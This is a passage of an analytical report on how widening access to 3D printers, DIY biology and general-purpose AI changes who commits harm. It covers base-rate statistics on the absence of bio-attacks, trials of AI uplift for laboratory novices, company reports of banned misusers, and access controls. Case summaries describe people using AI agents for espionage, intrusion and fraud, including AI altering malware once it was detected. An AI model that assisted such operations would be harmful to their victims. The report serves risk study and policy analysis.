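Supporters think these laws will help with the people whose access to guns a printer increases most. Gun-safety advocates worry about children and people with felony convictions, who cannot legally buy a gun. Samuel Levy of Everytown calls printing the new frontier in the fight against ghost guns. A blocked print job could well stop a curious teenager who has a new printer and doesn't know how to bypass the software.

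It is much less likely to stop someone determined. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supports the laws but told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. More than three million printers already exist, and people will be able to use or resell them for years. British car thieves responded to steering locks on new cars by stealing older ones, and anyone set on printing a gun could similarly use an older printer. An American could also buy a kit or an ordinary gun.

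The digital-rights group EFF raises a different objection, that the software will block harmless objects. A pipe can look like part of a gun, and a wall hook like a conversion part. Even an accurate filter would have this problem because so few print jobs are for guns. Suppose 100 jobs in every million are for gun parts, and the software catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. It would stop 99 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. EFF also warns that checking designs on a remote server would expose people's private and commercial work.

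The National Rifle Association describes homemade guns as an American tradition and objects that the laws burden only people who obey them. This objection is overstated, because the extra effort will also deter some people who would break the law. But it is partly right, because most American hobbyists can buy a gun legally and have shown no wish to hurt anyone.

New York's ban on files may be more useful for arresting people than for keeping files from them. Copies already exist in many countries, and New York cannot recall them. But a third of the incidents in the extremist dataset involved only files, so police in some countries were able to act before anyone had made a weapon. New York's possession rule requires proof that the person meant to make a gun illegally. Prosecutors will probably use it mostly against people already suspected because of threats, purchases or an attempt to sell,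 and it will rarely reach an isolated attacker who has told nobody.

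## What does the lack of attacks from DIY biology show?

DIY biology has been around longer than printed guns, yet no DIY biologist is publicly known to have attacked anyone with a pathogen. People who doubt that wider access leads to catastrophe often cite this record. How reassuring it is depends on why nobody has attacked, and on how much we can learn from 18 years without an attack if such attacks might be very rare but catastrophic.

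### Who practises DIY biology

*Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, dates the idea of amateur biotechnology to around 2000. In 2005 the researcher Rob Carlson described in *Wired* how he had built a lab in his garage with equipment bought online. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell, who had ties to professional synthetic biology, started the message board DIYbio.org, which advertised gatherings in bars where people extracted DNA from strawberries. After the 2008 recession, shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment on eBay, and hobbyists pooled money to open shared "community labs", first in Brooklyn and then in Sunnyvale, California.

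By 2013 the message board had 3,300 members, and there were at least 14 community labs in Europe and North America. Grushkin and colleagues surveyed 359 DIY biologists early that year. Nearly half had a master's degree or a doctorate, though not necessarily in biology. Only 8% worked exclusively at home, and 28% also worked in an academic, corporate or government laboratory.

Most were doing fairly simple things. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria, but only 13% had synthesized one, which Grushkin and colleagues call a first step in basic bioengineering. Just 12 of 210 people had worked with anything that needed more than minimal safety precautions, and this was mostly human cells that don't cause disease on their own. Grushkin and colleagues concluded that creating a new pathogen was far beyond the abilities of most of the community.

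The survey was done 13 years ago. A third of active participants had joined in the second half of 2012, so many were still beginners when surveyed, and the report predicted that the community would become more capable. The survey was also voluntary and online, so someone planning an attack would presumably have ignored it.

Low skill may not be the only reason for the lack of attacks. Someone doing anything alarming in a shared laboratory would have to hide it from the other members, and most directors of American community labs had a contact at the FBI. This informal supervision doesn't cover people who work alone at home.

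Some early warnings were clearly overconfident. A congressional commission predicted in 2008 that the United States would suffer a bioterrorist attack by 2013, and *The Atlantic* imagined anonymous biohackers designing a virus to kill the president in 2016. Nothing like that assassination happened. But a forecaster who had given it a 2% chance would also have expected it not to happen, so the failure of bold predictions is weak evidence against cautious ones.

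### Accidents, self-experiments and unlicensed laboratories

Accidents, self-experiments and unlicensed laboratories are sometimes confused with attacks. Self-experimenters mainly risk their own health. The American biohacker Josiah Zayner, for example, injected himself with a gene-editing preparation in 2017. An unlicensed laboratory breaks the law but may have an ordinary commercial purpose. In late 2022, a city official discovered one in a warehouse in Reedley, California. It held infectious material and belonged to a company that sold medical test kits, not to a hobbyist.

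None of these counts as a deliberate attack. But the Reedley laboratory shows that people can handle dangerous material without the authorities knowing, so the absence of known attacks doesn't prove that nobody has prepared one.

### Who has carried out biological attacks

The wider history of biological crime includes very few amateurs working alone with modern techniques. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a working paper later updated to the end of 2000, lists more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century, including some in which people only threatened to use a biological agent or only acquired one.

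| Type of perpetrator | Alleged cases | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 54 | 27 |
| Criminals | 82 | 56 |
| Could be either | 113 | 97 |

Almost all the confirmed cases in the last row were anthrax hoaxes. A hoax takes little more than an envelope and some powder, so it is the one form of biological crime that resembles casual misuse. Carus also found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties, but they lacked the ability.

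Three later or better-known cases show what kinds of people got further.

| Case | Who acted | Training and resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad-bar poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | Rajneeshees, members of a religious commune | A medical clinic with a laboratory, run by a nurse | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Attempted attacks, Japan, 1990s | The cult Aum Shinrikyo | Thousands of members, a lot of money, some trained scientists | No known casualties from biological agents |
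| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, according to the FBI | Decades of experience and a government laboratory | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |

Sceptics most often cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which purportedly released both anthrax and botulinum toxin without success. The cult had money and a strong wish to kill, but these were evidently not enough for a biological attack to succeed. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that experts are still not sure why the attacks failed. The cult then switched to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

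The anthrax letters suggest that professional training matters more. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, the only one of these three attackers to kill anyone with a biological agent was a specialist whose job gave him both the skill and the material, and background checks on hobbyists would have missed him.

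All three cases involved determined actors. The Rajneeshees wanted to keep voters at home during a local election and tested their method beforehand. Health officials first mistook the outbreak for a natural one and blamed food handlers. It was found to be deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leaders fell out. Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret. A count of known attacks could therefore be too low, especially for small attacks that failed or looked like food poisoning.

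### How much can zero events rule out?

Suppose attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−rT)

This chance drops to 5% when rT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if nothing has happened in T years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about

3/T

For the 18 years from 2008 to 2026, the limit is 3/18, or one attack every six years. If the true rate were one attack every ten years, there would still be a 17% chance of no attacks in 18 years, so we can't rule out that rate from the record.

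The expected harm also depends on how many people an attack would kill. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti (2025) estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 100,000 to 10 million people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million, and puts the current chance of one at 0.15% a year. The next table multiplies several death tolls by that rate and by the upper limit.

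| Deaths per attack | Deaths per year at one attack every six years | Deaths per year at 0.15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the anthrax letters | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 17,000 | 150 |
| 2.5 million | 420,000 | 3,800 |
| 10 million | 1.7 million | 15,000 |

This is why people on both sides can cite the same record. They disagree about how severe an attack could be, and a record with no attacks contains no information about that. Someone who thinks amateurs could at most manage a small poisoning will look at the top row and see a negligible problem, while someone who thinks an epidemic is possible will see from the lower rows that 18 years without an attack are compatible with an enormous expected loss.

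Waiting for more data won't settle the question, because lowering the upper limit to 0.15% a year would take 2,000 years without an attack. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and that every attack becomes known, and neither is certain.

We can learn even less from the record about how many hobbyists have bad intentions. If the movement had always had 3,300 members, as its message board did in 2013, its members would have accumulated 59,400 person-years by now. The upper limit is then about one attack a year for every 20,000 members. If the true rate were one attack a year for every million members, we would expect only 0.06 attacks so far. The lack of attacks would be unsurprising at that rate, so it doesn't count against Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would use such a tool for mass harm.

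### Lack of intent or practical difficulty

DIY biology may have led to no attacks because hardly anyone wants to attack people with disease, and those who do find it very hard. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a unit in an online course on non-proliferation, points out that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop the capability, and fewer still have tried to use them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* adds that living organisms behave unpredictably, so developing a weapon takes a lot of trial and error. It argues that the necessary skill is a greater barrier than the materials, and that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple.

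A second explanation attributes the lack of attacks almost entirely to difficulty. On this view, there have always been people willing to carry out a biological attack, Aum Shinrikyo among them, and they failed only because they didn't know how. If AI can supply what they lacked, the past is a poor guide to the future. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) criticizes the common assumption that inexperience in the laboratory will stop amateurs. "Tacit knowledge" means know-how that people learn by doing rather than reading. Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, think the term lumps together many skills, some of them basic, and that security experts rely on it too heavily.

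The history partly supports both explanations. Tens of thousands of professional biologists probably have the necessary skills and almost none have attacked anyone, which is good evidence that intent is rare. Aum Shinrikyo's failure despite its intent is good evidence that difficulty also matters. But rare intent offers only limited reassurance because, as Bostrom argues, attempts become more likely as more people gain the ability, even if the share who would try stays the same.

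### The GovAI model of lone attackers

Righetti's report estimates how many people could build a virus and start an epidemic, alone or in a very small group, and how many of them would try. It leaves out states, larger organizations and diseases that don't spread from person to person. Its AI scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to build a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps them produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

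The last column of the table is the product of the report's estimates, and it doesn't account for people who are caught or whose virus fails to spread. Each cell gives the value today, then the value with such AI.

| Group | People | Share able to build the virus | Would try in a year, per million able | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
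| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |
| All | 220 million | | | 0.017 → 0.190 |

In the model, the specialists are less than 0.1% of people but would make about half of all attempts today. With AI, their share of attempts would fall to about a tenth, and most attempts would come from graduates with no special training in virology. The attackers would still be determined, but they would come from a far larger group.

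Righetti estimates that the chance of a lone-actor epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death estimates are lower than 2.5 million multiplied by each probability, probably because they are medians, while a few very bad scenarios raise the 2.5 million figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

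Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. The share of people who would try is the hardest number to check, because nobody has a good way to find out whether it is 0.03 per million graduates or ten times that.

The lack of attacks from DIY biology is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Eighteen years without an attack would be 97% likely if the yearly risk were 0.15%, and 84% likely if it were 1.0%. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally plausible should move only from 50:50 to 54:46 in favor of the lower rate.

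The lack of attacks puts only a loose limit on how often capable people attempt one, so it doesn't show that the future will be safe. By Righetti's estimates, about 430,000 people can already build such a virus, which adds up to 7.7 million person-years since 2008 if the number has been constant. If none of them tried, the upper limit is 0.4 attempts a year per million capable people, roughly ten times what the model assumes. AI would raise the number of capable people to about 4.3 million, and the same upper limit would allow 1.7 attempts a year instead of one every six years.

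### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI makes more people capable. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering exam questions is different from helping a beginner do lab work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. They had about three days to do a harmless task with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by luck about 26% of the time. Experts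 helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what people could do alone.

The research organization Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other group could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

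In the AI group, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

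So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Experts and forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, in a survey described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

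The Active Site study is more informative about Righetti's threshold. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% range from −10 to +7, so the 10-point gain assumed in the GovAI scenario looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The real task would also be harder, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps separately.

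About 94% of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were paid hourly and had 156 hours of laboratory time. This suggests that AI that raised the success rate would mostly help people who were already prepared to work for months, and would not make biology something a bored person tries on impulse, as they might a nudify app.

### Why newer models may help more

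AI has already made a large difference to biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on several sets of tasks. But the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

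Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan that people with only the internet had. If 20% succeeded without AI, for instance, those odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times the success rate. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but it gives no success rates, so it's impossible to compare that finding with Active Site's.

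Small laboratory studies don't agree on whether AI helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews trials involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of a benefit. People with some training may gain more than complete beginners, which the large trials of novices would not detect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a basic university education in biology helps users ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers.

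A reanalysis of the Active Site trial makes its result less reassuring, because it suggests that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than many people had concluded from the low success rates. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. The original figures implied that 56 people in the AI group started from a correct plan and only 12 (21%) carried it out. The notebooks showed that just 29 used a correct plan in their final attempt, so the success rate among them was 41%. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI.

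The 41% may be too high, since people who arrived at a correct plan were probably more able than the rest, and the reanalysis covers only one task in the sequence. Still, it suggests that weaknesses in the models caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. These findings support the view that AI is making the work easier, though they can't show how much more often people would succeed with the newer models.

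Answering that requires another laboratory trial, and companies are releasing models faster than anyone can run these trials. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small test of whether its model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants only wrote plans, and the results were not statistically significant. The company's laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are still at an early stage.

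## Who misuses general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI includes chatbots, image and video generators, and agents (systems that carry out long series of steps with little supervision). Unlike the makers of 3D printers or laboratory equipment, the companies that run these systems can see much of what their customers do, but nobody seems to have published a count of the people who misuse the systems. The best evidence comes from databases of publicly reported incidents and from the companies' reports on accounts they have banned. The databases contain many scams and deepfakes that take little skill, while the company reports describe many spies, criminals and propagandists.

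### What incident databases record

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar public archive. The most common cause of harm they found was malicious use, in which someone used AI to help harm others (198 incidents, or 40%). Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating, and 23 involved people who relied on AI for professional work without checking it properly.

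Most of the malicious incidents involved deepfakes. People impersonated executives to defraud companies, fabricated scenes with politicians, or made sexual deepfakes. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, which found that most harms were not malicious. Generative tools may therefore be unusually convenient for hurting others.

Making a deepfake usually takes little expertise. In a 2024 taxonomy, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that most reported misuse of generative AI needed little technical skill. But people who misuse AI without much skill may still be determined. A fraudster who imitates an executive's voice may need only a cheap app, yet may have spent weeks studying the company.

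Li and colleagues recorded who was harmed but not who caused the harm, so their figures don't distinguish casual misusers from determined ones. They also counted events, so a prank with one fake video and a scam with thousands of victims can each count as one incident. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. They warn that the databases probably contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few cases of people secretly using AI at work or university.

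### Millions of bans and a few dozen cases

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its next update. The company reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and its latest count for the first half of 2026 is 11.4 million (Anthropic, 2026).

These figures are a poor measure of misuse because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. They can include people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Some bans were also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. In late 2024 it overturned one ban for every 24 appeals.

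The eightfold jump could reflect more misuse, better detection, or more fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes Chinese AI companies that used networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The networks it attributes to Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu had roughly 12,000 accounts together. That is about 0.1% of 11.4 million, so fake accounts could explain the jump only if there were far more such networks.

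Companies describe only a tiny fraction of what they ban. OpenAI had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks since February 2024, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's 2026 report covers a few dozen cases. The table shows the range of people involved, using examples from Anthropic's report except in the last row, which comes from a separate Anthropic study.

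| Kind of actor | Example | People or accounts | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked | Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European governments | Not published | Automated much of the work, and altered malicious software when security products detected it |
| State-linked | A surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | One subscriber, probably a consultant | Did most of the engineering for a system covering about 25 million SIM cards |
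| Criminal group | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Several operators, total not published | Searched for exposed passwords and worked through unfamiliar systems, sometimes within hours |
| Dishonest business | A Chinese studio's dating apps | Many accounts, total not published | Posed as 4,700 people in chats with at least 25,000 users over two weeks |
| Lone offender | A French-speaking political hacker | One person using stolen access | Helped one person target 42 organizations and get into at least 14 |
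| Lone offender | A producer of fake political news in Bangladesh | One person, 29 accounts | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Less skilled users | Low- and mid-skilled hackers among 832 banned accounts | Not published separately | Helped with work inside other people's networks as well as preparation |

OpenAI has found a similar mixture. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Many of these groups already existed and used AI to work faster. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they generally added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it.

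Some of the actors are suppliers that work for a few clients with a definite political aim, unlike nudify sites, which equip large numbers of casual users. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that changed its political position to suit whoever was paying. In March 2025, Anthropic had described a commercial network that ran influence campaigns for several clients. Resellers of AI access are more like nudify sites, since one of them served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single Claude account.

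"Misuse" in these reports also includes acts by people who may have meant no harm. For instance, Anthropic includes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research by people it describes as working scientists, and it doesn't allege that they intended to hurt anyone.

### More output, but often no audience

AI let propagandists produce much more content, but the content usually had little visible effect. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew hardly any observable response from real readers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, that also attracted little or no engagement. A social media team at a private company with government clients apparently ran one of them.

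AI raised the number of acts, but the average harm per act stayed close to zero. AI could write stories for influence operations but couldn't supply an audience. The operations with the widest reach in Anthropic's report used state media, including radio and television stations that already had one.

Fraud is different because a scammer doesn't need a broad audience. In two weeks, the dating studio sent about 2.36 million AI-written messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. It also paid people to make video calls so that the apps would seem genuine. But the published figures don't include how many users lost money, or how much.

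### Skill and risk among 832 hackers

The largest published sample of AI misusers covers cybercrime. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and scored its risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the AI could help, and the actual or possible damage.

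Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other components of the score, accounting for about 8% of their variation. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more dangerous things.

That interpretation calls for caution. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, and leaving out ordinary users and minor offenders can make a correlation look weaker than it is in the wider population. Claude also graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so someone with AI-written tools may look more expert than they are. The score is a judgement about risk and does not measure how much harm anyone did.

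The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute part of the increase to people asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

### Cases that go unseen

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". In a similar report a year earlier, Anthropic (2025) described its investigators' work as finding sophisticated cases. If an automated filter closes a casual misuser's account after one request, nobody is likely to write a case study about it. The reports are therefore good evidence that determined actors use AI, but very weak evidence of what share of misusers they are.

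News databases over-represent cases that attract attention, and a journalist may never hear about a threatening message that someone wrote with a chatbot. Goldstein and Sastry argue that observed cases can still show what misusers are trying to do. These cases are less useful for estimating how many misusers there are, because each source uses different criteria for recording them.

A company also sees only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that people often combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. Someone running a large operation could therefore look like a minor misuser to each AI company involved.

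Open-weight models create the largest gap, because the developer has no log of what casual or determined misusers run at home. In the incidents where Li and colleagues could identify the nudify tool, it was built on an openly available image model, and many of the tool's customers were probably casual misusers. Among determined misusers, the consultant for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to write the surveillance software but designed the finished system to run on local models. Anthropic could ban the account, but that didn't affect the system already in use. OpenAI reports that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations also favours locally run Chinese models.

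If the most careful actors prefer local models, company records will omit some of the most determined people as well as many of the most casual. It isn't clear which omission is larger.

### How many acts per account?

No developer of a major chatbot seems to have published a table like the one for Grok, which gives the number of accounts that committed one, two or more acts. Such a table would help settle who does most of the harm, but the closest published figures measure other things.

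| What one would want to know | What companies have published |
|---|---|
| How many people misuse the system | Anthropic's total bans, with no breakdown by reason |
| How many harmful acts each account commits | Counts for a few individual cases |
| How varied each account's methods are | A median of 16 attack techniques per account in Guru and colleagues' sample |
| How many accounts each person has | Individual cases, such as 29 accounts for one person |
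| How many people each misuser harms | Partial figures for a few cases |

Half the accounts used at least 16 different techniques, but this median doesn't show how many attacks they carried out or how many victims they had, if any. The average is 16.7, so the number of techniques per account doesn't have the long tail that acts per person often has. The number of techniques is also a poor guide to severity. The account behind a large espionage campaign in 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

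Child protection figures have a similar gap. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. It did not publish how many accounts these reports concerned, so the number of users reported could be nearly as high or much lower.

Even a complete list of banned accounts would hide repeat offenders. If a company bans people after their first detected violation, most of the accounts it records will have only one, and people who return under new names will look like new offenders. OpenAI (2025) linked one Russian-speaking malware developer to several accounts. The Bangladeshi producer of fake news used 29 accounts in rotation. Divided evenly, his 300 or more false stories come to about ten per account, which could look like the work of 29 moderately active people.

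His case also shows how hard it is to define a single act of misuse. His program produced 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts in each batch, so the published totals imply at least 100 batches. One could reasonably count this as one campaign, 100 uses of the program, or 300 false stories.

### Do agents separate effort from scale?

When every act takes effort, someone who commits hundreds has usually spent a lot of time on it. Agents could change this, because one instruction can start a long series of acts. A simple way to see the effect is to separate the time needed to set up a method from the time each act then takes:

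number of acts = (hours a person will spend − hours of set-up) ÷ hours per act

As a made-up example, suppose an act takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes one minute of the person's time, but building the agent takes six hours. Setting up a ready-made agent takes 15 minutes.

| Hours the person will spend | Acts by hand | Acts with an agent they build | Acts with a ready-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
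| 1 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 7 | 7 | 60 | 405 |
| 10 | 10 | 240 | 585 |

Someone willing to spend ten hours is only 43% more determined than someone willing to spend seven, but if each builds their own agent, the first commits four times as many acts. Harm could therefore become more concentrated without the heaviest users being much more determined. A ready-made agent turns someone with an hour to spare into a repeat misuser who commits 45 acts, so whoever supplies the agent is very important.

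Anthropic found that several hacking operations used ready-made, publicly available software for running AI agents, or versions adapted from it. But the number of people who downloaded such software, tried it once and gave up is unknown.

The French-speaking hacker in the first table shows what one person can do with AI agents. In spring 2026 the hacker targeted European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers, using agents to look for weaknesses and check the results. The attacks lasted a month and used AI access stolen from legitimate customers. The hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including information about people's opinions. The hacker then built a hidden website where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

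This shows that one person can attack many organizations in a short time, but this person was clearly determined. The hacker built specialized tools, developed a new way into some websites with Claude's help, and left hidden ways to get back in. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to judge, but nobody can observe how many of the 42 organizations the same person would have reached without AI. A single successful case also can't show how often less committed people manage anything similar.

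The larger sample suggests that few people who misused an AI agent ran automated attacks with it, at least until March 2026. About 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software as an agent, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Far more (67%) asked for help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. However, the more recent cases in Anthropic's 2026 report suggest that automated attacks are becoming more common.

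People also kept the most important decisions for themselves in the hacking cases Anthropic described, choosing the targets, reviewing the results and working out how to profit. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic expects automation mainly to lower the cost of each attack, which makes less valuable targets worth pursuing. If so, agents would add many smaller harms as well as helping with a few large ones.

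The best documented cases of repeated AI misuse with little personal commitment may involve employees. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence operation that collected information on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. A single office used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. Someone doing this as an ordinary office job may have no strong wish to hurt the people in the files, while the employer supplies the determination and most of the money.

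## Which controls on access to AI stop which misusers?

An access control is any rule or technical measure that determines who may use an AI system or which of its abilities they may use. AI companies can refuse certain requests, charge a fee, ban accounts, check identities, leave dangerous material out of training, or keep a model on their own servers. A bored teenager, a habitual harasser and someone who has planned an attack for months will react very differently to these controls. The controls all hinder people who have done nothing wrong, too.

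### Harm prevented and use lost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the misuse-use trade-off. They compare the harm a control prevents with the value of the legitimate use it destroys:

harm prevented ÷ use lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a use)

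If the product is above 1, the control prevents more harm than it costs, leaving aside the expense of running it. (In words, the paper defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but only the version in its equation fits the rest of the argument.)

Suppose 3% of the edits people make with a photo tool are misuse, close to the share in the Delft team's sample of Grok images, and each misuse does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary edit does good. The value ratio is then 0.62. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 2% of ordinary edits has a targetedness ratio of 45, so the harm it prevents is about 28 times the good it blocks. If only one use in a million were a misuse, the same filter would be worthwhile only if each misuse did at least 22,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use did good. Help with a pandemic virus would easily do that much harm, unlike help with a rude message.

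Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to remove harmful content or punish the person responsible after the misuse, when it is clearer what someone has done. They think restricting abilities makes sense when these later measures are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be precise. Preventing misuse can also make a tool more useful to everyone else. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

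The table shows what each control demands of different people.

| Control | Casual misuser | Repeat misuser | Determined actor | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Must look elsewhere or give up | Meets the obstacle every time | Loses time, or does that step without AI | People with harmless requests that look suspicious |
| Payment wall | Must pay to act on an impulse | Pays once for many acts | Treats it as a small expense | People with little money or no bank card |
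| Account ban | Faces no obstacle until after the act | Loses the account and must start again | May need only one act | People banned by mistake |
| Identity check | Must attach a real name to the act | Cannot easily shed a bad record | Must pass as a legitimate user | Everyone who hands over documents, or has none |
| Removal of training material | Needs another model, or someone to adapt this one | The same, but only once | Must supply the missing knowledge | People whose legitimate work needs that knowledge |
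| Withheld weights | Must use the company's service | Acts where the company can see | Must accept the company's limits or a weaker model | Researchers and others who need their own copy |

### Refusals and filters

Some filters check users' requests, and others check the model's output. xAI introduced Grok's image-editing feature with weak safeguards and tightened them within weeks, which makes it close to a before-and-after test.

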